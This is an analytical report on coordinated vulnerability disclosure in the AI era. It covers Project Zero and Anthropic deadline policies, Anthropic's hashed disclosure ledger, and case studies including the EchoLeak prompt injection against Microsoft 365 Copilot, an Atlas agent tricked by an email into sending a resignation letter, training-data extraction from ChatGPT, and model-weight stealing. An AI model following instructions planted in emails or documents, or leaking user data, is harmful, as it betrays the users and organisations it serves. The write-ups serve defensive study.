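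The team gave three reasons. AI models help attackers find flaws faster, so an embargo protects users less. They also help attackers work out an attack from a patch faster, which weakens the case for waiting 30 days after a patch is released. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with each vendor over whether a flaw counts as fixed or qualifies for extra days. Some vendors had made that harder to judge by temporarily switching off the vulnerable code to protect users instead of patching it.

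An experiment by Anthropic supports the second reason. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, the company gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox. In about twelve hours, the model produced working attacks for eight of the flaws they fixed. The first was ready 18 days before Mozilla shipped the patched browser to users. If an attacker can do the same, withholding a written explanation of the flaw for another month doesn't help much.

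But the same ability makes it more dangerous to publish an unpatched flaw. In 2019 Project Zero defended the practice by arguing that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took considerable work, and that anyone able to do it could usually have attacked some other way. That argument was reasonable when the work required rare skills, but it is weaker if a model can easily do much of it. Vendors raised a version of this worry when the team consulted them. They warned that switching immediately to a short deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes.

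Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose that vendors with a 90-day limit fix 97 out of 100 flaws on day 85 and the other three on day 120, for an average of about 90 units of damage. With a 30-day limit, suppose vendors that meet it finish on day 28 and those that miss it finish on day 60. The shorter limit then leads to less damage on average unless vendors miss it for more than about 40% of flaws. If AI doubles the daily damage from secret flaws and changes nothing else, this threshold rises to 77%. If AI instead doubles the daily damage from public, unpatched flaws, the threshold falls to 22%. If it doubles both, the threshold stays at about 40%.

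So evidence that AI has made attackers faster does not by itself support a shorter deadline. That depends on whether AI helps them more with secret flaws or with publicly disclosed ones, and Project Zero has not published an estimate of either. The staged schedule at least lets Project Zero see how many vendors miss the 60-day deadline before it moves to 30 days.

Project Zero kept three exceptions. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day limit for flaws already under attack. The team may publish early if others have already released the details or if the vendor asks it to. It may also give hardware makers more time, as it did when it allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

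### Thousands of reports from Claude

Project Zero had reported about two thousand flaws in eleven years. Anthropic passed that number within about a year by using Claude to search open-source software. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic and the firms had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

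Anthropic's 12% (629 of 5,087) and Project Zero's 95.5% measure different things. Project Zero counted how many flaws vendors fixed before a deadline. Anthropic's total includes reports that maintainers had received only days before 2 November, too recently to have missed a 90-day limit. The failure rate would be the share of reports at least 90 days old that had no patch on day 90.

The reports also vary in quality. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without review by an outside firm, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives. Even the firms' 94.2% includes flaws that were already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they lie in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Some of the reports will therefore never lead to a patch. Anthropic may also not know about every patch.

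However, some maintainers missed the deadline. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that on 16 November Anthropic said it was holding reports of serious flaws that had passed 90 days without publication, and that it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have been kind to the maintainers, but it weakens the deadline as a threat. In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, the vendor hurries because it expects publication, and a maintainer who has watched Anthropic let a deadline pass has less reason to expect publication next time.

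### A public ledger of secret flaws

Outsiders can follow some of this because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters that a standard mathematical procedure computes from a document. Anyone can recompute the hash from the document, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, and changing a single letter gives a completely different result. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure, which works as follows:

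1. Anthropic writes up a finding, including the project, the location of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it, and publishes only the hash and a date.
2. After it reports the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings, the date of discovery and the status of the report.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the document itself. Readers can then compute its hash and check that it matches.

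A match proves that Anthropic has not changed the document since it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real or that Anthropic found it on the stated date. That date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance in the ledger. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger can confirm only that the hash existed by the time they saved it.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, more than the number of reports, because it also covers findings that Anthropic had not yet reported or had withdrawn. Hashes stay in the ledger permanently, so the company can't quietly delete its mistakes. It corrected one mistake that month by lowering its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated its own findings.

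Like Project Zero's early notices, Anthropic's ledger gives the public partial information during the embargo. The notices name the product but not the severity, and the ledger does the reverse. Leaving out the product makes the ledger less useful to a company deciding what to watch, but it also gives attackers no hint of where to look.

About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten unpublished flaws had passed 90 days and another 168 would do so within a month. He could count them because the ledger gives dates even for flaws that are still secret. He thought the following month would show whether Anthropic took its policy seriously. Anthropic was still holding overdue reports in November, which suggests that his question was warranted.

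Garrity complained that the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws and left out a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise the model. Anthropic has since added that flaw and many more CVE numbers to its list. Garrity also objected that the severity ratings came without the underlying Common Vulnerability Scoring System scores, so nobody could check why Claude rated flaws higher than human reviewers did.

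He calculated that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all 23,019 of its candidate flaws, and he expected other people with AI tools to find many of them first. By November the company had reported more than three times as many flaws as when he wrote, but the number of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900. Many of those may be false alarms. The real flaws among them remain unpatched, and no deadline applies to a flaw until somebody reports it.

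### Anthropic's shorter limits

For reports from 1 January 2027 onward, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Flaws under active attack keep their seven-day deadline, which may be extended by another seven days.

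Anthropic defends the change much as Project Zero does. Its old policy was based on the assumptions that people write patches at human speed and that others rarely find the same flaw, and the company believes neither still holds. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but the parts of the announcement quoted in the press don't include a rediscovery rate.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its publication deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because it affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. In the simple model, this argument is incomplete because each day of delay does more harm when the flaw is more severe. Using severity has a practical drawback, however, because Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, and a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high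 gains 15 days.

They also disagree about what happens after a patch. Anthropic generally waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details, even though its Firefox experiment suggests that a capable attacker needs only hours to build an attack. The wait may still protect users from attackers who would copy a published attack but not build their own. If a maintainer fixes a serious flaw on day 20, the full details come out on day 50. If the fix would take until day 50 or day 85, they come out on day 30 unless Anthropic grants an extension. A maintainer who meets the limit therefore gets extra time before the details are published, as under the 90+30 rule that Project Zero has just abandoned.

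Anthropic's policy is not entirely clear about when it will share details. Anthropic promises in one sentence to share them after the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first, but in another to wait 30 days after the patch. Garrity noticed the same contradiction when the periods were 90 and 45 days. The policy most likely means that Anthropic publishes a general description first and the full details later, but a maintainer planning a release would want to confirm this.

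The new limits do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those findings. Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor for flaws that require a change to an internet standard and for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

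### Whether to keep embargoes at all

Some maintainers would go further and drop the embargo for flaws that AI tools find. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find what a language model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that his team was already receiving duplicate reports from independent groups during embargoes. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle added that the developers of the Linux kernel and of several servers for the internet's address system seemed to agree with Stanley.

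ROI AI, a company that had been sending AI-assisted reports to projects, thought this was absurd. It argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. It had also reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without anyone calling them duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that overworked maintainers often no longer answer bad reports, so their silence is weak evidence that the flaws were new. He also argued that secrecy slows the repair, and that if an attacker may already have found the flaw with the same tool, a careful maintainer should refuse the embargo and fix it in public as quickly as possible.

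The earlier numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a project can repair a flaw in 8 days in the open, but needs 20 days under embargo because fewer people may work on it. If the flaw causes 1 unit of damage a day while secret and 5 while public, the embargo leads to 20 units of damage and open repair to 40. Open repair is better only when a supposedly secret flaw causes more than 2 units a day. Bachmeyer's advice to treat the flaw as already public amounts to setting both rates at 5, so the faster method always results in less damage. ROI AI assumed that secrecy still reduced the damage.

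Lang's observation shows that flaws are sometimes rediscovered during embargoes, but not how often, and it concerns people who reported what they found. Bachmeyer's argument, like Willy Tarreau's, applies better to flaws that common tools find easily than to flaws that are hard to find. A maintainer reading a single report often can't tell which kind of flaw it describes, but two reports of the same flaw in one week are fairly good evidence that it is easy to find. Curl's later compromise, which keeps only high and critical flaws private, avoids this question because it depends on how much damage a flaw could do.

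### The people who write the patches

Dropping the embargo can make repair easier, but a shorter deadline requires the same people to work faster. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned after the November announcements that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, which quotes him, also cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Vendors had told Project Zero that those unable to meet an immediate 30-day deadline might stop trying, while others might meet it but neglect more severe flaws reported by other finders.

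Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. This is the most direct evidence that 30 days is possible. But Silvanovich did not say how many flaws that was, and her team checks its reports carefully and often suggests a patch. A project that can fix a few such flaws quickly may still be unable to fix fifty reported by several finders at once.

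To reduce the work for maintainers, Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with them before sending a project a large batch of reports. Maintainers still have to check that each patch is correct and breaks nothing else. While Anthropic holds back reports to keep to the agreed pace, anyone else who finds those flaws can exploit them.

A 30-day deadline can expire while a team is away. The curl project began a break from vulnerability reports on 1 July 2026. A finder who started a strict 30-day clock that day would have published the flaw on 31 July, three days before the team was due back. Anthropic's policy allows for an extension in such a case, but the exceptions in Project Zero's rule for 2028 do not include a team's need for rest.

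## EchoLeak: a prompt injection handled as a software vulnerability

The flaws that Project Zero and Anthropic report are mistakes in code, which a programmer who understands them can usually correct. In January 2025 Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, reported a less familiar kind of flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, could read an email from a stranger and follow instructions hidden in it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft treated it much as it would treat a bug in Word, with an embargo, a fix, a CVE number and an advisory.

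Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the material that the employee can open, including email, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It passes whatever seems relevant to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker needed only to email an employee. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could send confidential material to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. Aim's report on the flaw, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), listed the data at risk as the whole chat history, everything Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. As far as Aim knew, company administrators had no setting that would have stopped the attack.

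### Five months under embargo

Aim's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. The main account of what happened next comes from Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, who spoke to Fortune. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Aim contacted Microsoft in January, and that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further security problems around the flaw in May. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

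Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the report to January and the finished patch to May. So does *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), but it relies largely on Aim for its dates. Neither Microsoft's advisory (reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025) nor Aim's report gives the date when Aim contacted Microsoft or when the fix went in. The CVE record (copied in GCVE, 2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April. That date fits Gruss's account but is weak evidence for it, because vendors can reserve numbers before they need them.

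The publication date is more certain. Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June 2025 at 9:22 a.m. New York time. Fortune's article, which Aim had arranged in advance, is timestamped 8:00 a.m., so it apparently came out before the record. Aim's report is now dated 31 May on the website of Cato Networks, where Aim's research team now works. That is probably the date of a draft, because according to Microsoft's advisory, nobody had publicly disclosed the flaw before the advisory came out.

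Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, so the embargo lasted at least 131 days, longer than CERT/CC's 45 or Project Zero's 90. Aim chose to wait until the flaw was completely fixed. A finder with a strict 90-day limit would have published between 1 April and 1 May, before Microsoft had finished the fix, and customers could have protected themselves only by giving up Copilot.

No one has reported any harm from the wait. Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected customers, Aim knew of no victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. These statements probably aren't independent, since Microsoft holds most of the records that could show an attack.

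Novelty only partly explains the delay, because Microsoft had already spent about five months on a closely related problem when Aim's report arrived. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That flaw also let a hostile email make Copilot collect private data from the inbox, but the data got out only if the user clicked a link.

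### Why the usual process worked

Microsoft ran the whole service, so Aim could report the flaw to one company, and that company could fix it. Copilot's use of OpenAI's GPT-4 might have complicated the repair, but the attack also relied on conventional weaknesses in the software around the model. Microsoft could block the attack there without waiting for a better model.

The harm was also familiar. An outsider could read an organisation's private documents, which security teams have long treated as a breach of confidentiality. Microsoft did not have to decide whether a particular answer from Copilot was dangerous, as a company must when someone reports a jailbreak.

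Once the fix was ready, all Copilot customers received it at the same time. *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports, describes this as an advantage of cloud services over installed software. Aim could therefore publish its full method with the advisory without putting any customer at risk from that attack.

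Customers of other products were less safe. Aim thought that other assistants might have similar flaws, and Gruss hoped that publication would make their vendors "wake up". But attackers could use the same details, and some of those products may have had no fix. Aim was offering its clients temporary protection for other AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to stress how widespread the problem was. Willison gave it some independent support in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a note on Aim's report, where he called the flaw an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

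That history also weakens the boldest claim about EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak from an AI system in production. Aim makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, calling it the first such attack on a major AI product that needed no particular action from the user.

### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5, or high. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a figure for how easy a flaw is to exploit with a figure for the damage. They agreed on 3.9 for ease, because the attack worked over the internet and needed neither an account nor, in their view, any help from the victim. The rest of the calculation differed:

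- NVD: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) = 9.3, after rounding

The factor of 1.08 applies when the "scope" changes, which means the damage spreads beyond the flawed component to something with separate access controls. Microsoft apparently regarded an employee's mail and files as separate from Copilot, while NVD treated all of these as one system. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity, as if the attacker could alter something as well as read it. The scope change accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores, and the integrity loss accounts for the other 0.7.

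Neither answer is obviously wrong. CVSS requires scorers to decide where one component ends and the next begins, which is hard for an assistant like Copilot because its purpose is to work across many of them. User involvement is similarly awkward to score. The employee had to ask Copilot something before the attack could happen, but people who have Copilot do that as part of their normal work. If Microsoft had counted the employee's question as user interaction, its score would have fallen to 8.2.

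It is unusual for the vendor to give the higher score, because bounties give vendors a reason to understate severity. Unlike curl's "high" rating, EchoLeak's critical rating did not lead to updates for customers to install. The rating embarrassed Microsoft, but it was also the reason the flaw qualified for a public record under the company's policy.

### An advisory with nothing to install

In earlier years, Microsoft would probably have published less about a flaw like EchoLeak. In 2019 the CVE programme changed its rules to allow CVE numbers for flaws in cloud services if customers or other companies had to act. In 2022 MSRC wrote that customers almost always had to do something about the flaws in its CVE records. Other cloud providers also generally did not publicise flaws they had fixed themselves.

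Some finders objected to this. According to TechTarget, the security company Tenable complained that Microsoft had silently patched a flaw in its cloud service without notifying Tenable, which had reported the flaw. Bob Huber, Tenable's chief security officer, saw some need for a common way to name cloud flaws but cared much more about openness.

In June 2024, Microsoft changed its policy to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't have to do anything, according to MSRC's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). New CVE rules encouraged this by advising vendors to disclose any flaw that either could cause significant harm or requires other people to act or assess their risk. Microsoft added a label and a filter so that administrators could skip records that required no action from them.

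EchoLeak's advisory follows this policy. It says that there is no link to an update because Microsoft has already dealt with the flaw, and that the record exists "to provide further transparency". Its one-sentence description says that "AI command injection" let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, but does not mention email or the kinds of documents at risk.

A company can still use the record to decide how much confidential material Copilot should be able to read, since it shows that a stranger could once have obtained that material and that Microsoft considered this critical. But the record is little help to a customer trying to check whether it was attacked, because it doesn't include the dates when the flaw appeared or when Microsoft removed it. The customer has to trust Microsoft's assurance that nobody was affected.

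Other developers could learn much more from Aim's report than from the advisory. The advisory confirmed that the flaw had been real and that the attack path was closed, which made the report more credible and safer to publish. Permanent CVE numbers also let people count similar flaws. In October 2025 Microsoft published another critical flaw that could disclose information from Copilot, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists with the same 9.3 score and component ratings as EchoLeak. MSRC's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records one more, again with no action required from customers. These records don't establish that prompt injection was the cause each time, but they let a buyer see that information disclosure flaws in Copilot recur.

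Some of the data associated with CVE records is poorly suited to hosted services. In EchoLeak's record, the field for affected versions contains only a dash, because customers never had a version to choose. Security teams also use an automated estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw within 30 days. For EchoLeak, exploitDog showed 0.65% about eight months after publication, and by 16 November 2026 GCVE showed 7.17%. Unless Microsoft's May 2025 fix has failed, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw, so a team that ranks its work by this estimate would be giving EchoLeak attention it doesn't need.

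### The path and the class

Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further layers of defence. The update closed the particular path that Aim had found, as a patch would. It only mitigated prompt injection, the general weakness that makes such paths possible, because another email might manipulate Copilot by a different route.

Gruss attributed the weakness to AI agents processing trusted and untrusted material in the same "thought process". He compared it to the software flaws of the 1990s and expected that a lasting fix would require redesigning the models or the applications around them.

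In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more pessimistic argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a well-known attack in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending their own commands separately from the user's data, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

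A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark part of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but the model still processes everything the same way. David C therefore thought it "very possible" that nobody would ever fully mitigate prompt injection as they had SQL injection.

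His argument also makes Microsoft's classification of EchoLeak look odd. The CVE record assigns the flaw to a general category for injection, which covers software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input. A misplaced quotation mark in a database command is one such element, but an email that manipulates a language model may contain only ordinary sentences. Aim made a similar point when explaining why filters have trouble recognising these emails.

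David C recommended that developers limit what a successful attack can achieve. One rule he liked, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more access than that person has. Under this rule, Copilot would lose access to internal files as soon as it opened an outsider's email, so an attack like EchoLeak could still mislead it but would obtain no secrets. But the employee could no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's own contract, which is the sort of task people buy it for. David C concluded that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

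OpenAI reached a similar view two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The post compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’". OpenAI had trained a model to attack the Atlas agent by trial and error in a simulator. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email led the agent to send the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked and gave all users the new version.

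The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, so there were more instances to find. OpenAI was judging its own defences, and a company that sells agents benefits if customers regard some risk as unavoidable. But the admission also gives customers a reason to hesitate, and the NCSC, which does not sell agents, agrees with it.

Neither publication proves that a solution is impossible. David C's explanation concerns current language models, and Gruss mentioned research into models that distinguish instructions from data more reliably. Still, evidence from 2026 supports both publications. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had fixed another flaw, found by the security company Varonis. After one click on a link, Copilot would leak the user's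 name, location and details from past chats, even if the user closed the chat. New cases like this show that closing the path Aim found left others open, but not whether Copilot is becoming safer or more dangerous, since more people may now be looking for flaws.

### Reports that Microsoft turned away

Microsoft has not accepted every report of this kind. Checkmarx, which sells tools for checking software, found that an attacker could trick Copilot into sending secrets from a programmer's working environment to an outside server. Its demonstration leaked an Anthropic Claude key that Checkmarx had already cancelled. Microsoft replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability. Checkmarx published the demonstration and remarked that the reply matched the general attitude of companies that sell AI agents.

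As with EchoLeak, an outsider used the assistant to obtain something secret. A vendor could argue for treating the two cases differently because programmers choose which outside material their assistant works on, while office workers can't choose who emails them. That argument has some merit, but programmers routinely download other people's code and can't read all of it first.

In a second dispute, Microsoft gave a reason, though a thin one. According to HackingPassion, a security website, John Russell disclosed four findings about Copilot a week before the Varonis fix. One exposed Copilot's hidden instructions, another bypassed its limits on file uploads, and a third ran commands inside the isolated environment where Copilot does calculations and similar work. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", but Russell presented them as vulnerabilities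 anyway. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* describes the argument over whether bypassing a restriction is a security flaw or expected behaviour.

Microsoft's position is easier to understand here than in the Checkmarx case. As the two sites describe them, these findings let a user do things Microsoft had tried to prevent but, unlike EchoLeak, did not by themselves give anyone another person's data. A finding like Russell's could still matter as one step in a longer attack, because several weaknesses can combine into a critical one, as they did in Aim's chain.

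When a vendor rejects a report, no fix is coming to end the embargo, so the finder has to decide alone whether to publish. Another body could assign a CVE number, but only Microsoft can change its servers. A count of Copilot's CVE records also misses rejected reports, along with any flaw in the service that Microsoft accepted, rated below critical and fixed without a public record.

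## Training data extracted from ChatGPT: a 90-day embargo on a model flaw

Microsoft could block the EchoLeak attack by changing the software around its language model. In 2023, ten researchers, seven of them at Google DeepMind, found a flaw in the language model that ChatGPT runs on. The model had memorised parts of its training data, and the researchers could make it repeat them. They told OpenAI privately and published 90 days later, following Project Zero's practice. OpenAI blocked the input they had used, but the memorised text stayed in the model.

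### What the researchers recovered

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and it memorises some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant, a step called alignment, which makes it much less likely to reproduce its training data. In standard tests, ChatGPT seemed to leak training data about 50 times less than any earlier model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an input that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce memorised text about 150 times as often as under earlier attacks.

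The team spent $200 on usage fees and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. It estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The recovered passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and the abstract of a *Nature* article, and some contained real people's contact details. Of the outputs the team checked for personal information, 16.9% contained personal information that ChatGPT had memorised.

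Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers combined four public collections of training text, totaling nine terabytes, and searched them for exact matches to the passages. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched. They chose that threshold by comparing newer news articles with an older collection. Apart from quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

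This method probably undercounts. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, although only 70 were in their own collection. The method also can't confirm a leak of anything that was never public. The people whose phone numbers ChatGPT repeated had a reason to object, but the study doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained OpenAI's private material this way.

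### What the embargo kept secret

Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers did not understand what they had found until 31 July, when they matched long stretches of the output to a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published the paper 90 days later, on 28 November. They also sent early drafts to the developers of the open models they had studied.

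The embargo hid less than usual, because the exploit was already known. Several other people independently discovered it in early August, before OpenAI had the draft, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr at first, they did not realise that the output was training data. Security staff at Dropbox had found a related weakness in April and published it that summer, but they thought ChatGPT was making the text up.

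OpenAI and the researchers therefore mainly kept secret that the output contained training data. This may still have offered some protection, since few attackers would pay for thousands of pages of apparent nonsense. But anyone who pasted a sentence of the output into a search engine could have worked out what it was.

OpenAI added a filter that refused requests resembling the published attack. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), Dropbox's account of its later tests, dates the filter to the paper's release in one place and to some time afterwards in another. The researchers who published the attack thanked OpenAI for working with them on a mitigation and said they believed it was now safe to publish.

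Journalists then tried the attack. 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that ChatGPT had refused the request and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. Dark Reading could not reproduce the result either, but its article, *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data*, said it was unclear whether OpenAI had addressed the underlying issues. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Dark Reading's questions.

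### Stopping an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

Dark Reading's caution was justified. In their blog post, the researchers distinguished between a vulnerability, a weakness open to attack, and an exploit, a particular attack that uses it. OpenAI could stop their exploit fairly easily by filtering such requests or training ChatGPT to refuse them. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised a great deal of text and that an attacker could make it stop behaving like an assistant, perhaps with a completely different input.

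To fix the vulnerability, OpenAI would have had to change what the model had memorised, which further training doesn't seem to do. The team tested a second version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had probably adapted with different data, and found that it had memorised the same passages. Models tend to memorise repeated text, so removing duplicate documents before training helps a little, but models trained on deduplicated data still leaked almost as much. OpenAI would probably have needed a new model, and even that might have had the same weakness.

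Checking whether a fix has worked is also hard. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and prompted it with the beginning of each. It supplied the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases. A company that relied on this test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised very little, even though it had memorised every passage in the test.

Dropbox staff showed that the filter did not block every attempt to extract memorised data. On 8 January 2024, six weeks after the paper came out, they used a variant of the attack to make GPT-3.5 reproduce the documentation of a programming tool. The next day they extracted a passage of Genesis from GPT-4, which the paper had not tested. Neither text was sensitive.

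Dropbox reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for a 90-day embargo and confirmed that both findings were training data extraction vulnerabilities. By 29 January it had widened its filter, which was quick because this repair, like the first, changed only the filter. It then allowed Dropbox to publish on 19 March, 55 days after the report.

404 Media said OpenAI had patched ChatGPT, and the evidence was that one kind of request no longer worked. A patch to curl can be checked more directly, because anyone can read the old and new code and see that the mistake is gone. A customer deciding whether to train a model on medical records needs to know whether a vendor who says "patched" means that the flaw is gone or that one kind of request no longer works. Nasr and colleagues warned against using language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards, and that warning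 was just as relevant after OpenAI added its filter.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. If it ends when the vendor blocks the exploit, the public learns the method while variants of it may still work. If it lasts until the vendor fixes the vulnerability, it may last as long as the model is in use. A fixed 90-day limit sets the publication date but doesn't make publication safer.

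Publication was probably still right in this case. Other people already had the exploit, the confirmed passages were already online, and developers needed to know that alignment could hide memorisation from their tests. The case for publishing would be weaker for a model trained on private messages.

### Changing the interface

Several of the same researchers soon found a flaw that vendors could address more thoroughly, which let them recover part of a model itself instead of the text it had memorised. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) obtained the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer is a large table of numbers that turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every possible next token. They also determined the width of two GPT-3.5 models, a measure of size that OpenAI had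 not published.

The researchers realised in October 2023 that the attack would work on commercial models, and they notified the affected companies that December. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, and OpenAI later confirmed their results. The researchers deleted the data. They published the method but, at OpenAI's request, left out the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

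According to the team's blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out later that month, so both companies had a defence in place before publication, as in an ordinary software case.

The attack relied on two features of the developer interface. One gave the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, and the other let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely to appear. Together, they revealed a lot about the model's last layer, so OpenAI and Google restricted using both in the same request.

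That change came closer to a repair than the ChatGPT filter did, because it limited the information the vendor gave out, however an attacker worded the request. An interface has few enough features that a vendor can examine every combination, whereas a filter has to recognise hostile inputs among endless possible ones. The last layer is also meant to be in the model, and the flaw was only that the interface exposed it. Memorised text, by contrast, comes out in ChatGPT's ordinary answers, which OpenAI can't switch off without withdrawing the product.

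Even so, the change only mitigated the attack, which was still possible with one of the two features at about ten times the cost. The team had estimated that extracting the last layer of one GPT-3.5 model would cost about $2,000 with both. An increase to about $20,000 would deter a student but would be unlikely to deter a rival company.

Removing the second feature altogether would have stopped every version of the attack in the paper. Anthropic had never offered it and was never vulnerable. But developers had legitimate uses for the feature, such as keeping a model's output within a required format or imitating the effect of further training. Carlini and colleagues considered several other defences, each with its own cost:

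- A list of forbidden tokens could replace the feature, but would preserve only some of its uses.
- Random noise in the probabilities would make them less useful to everyone.
- A limit on the number of queries about each prompt would require the vendor to keep track of all its users' queries, which is a privacy risk.

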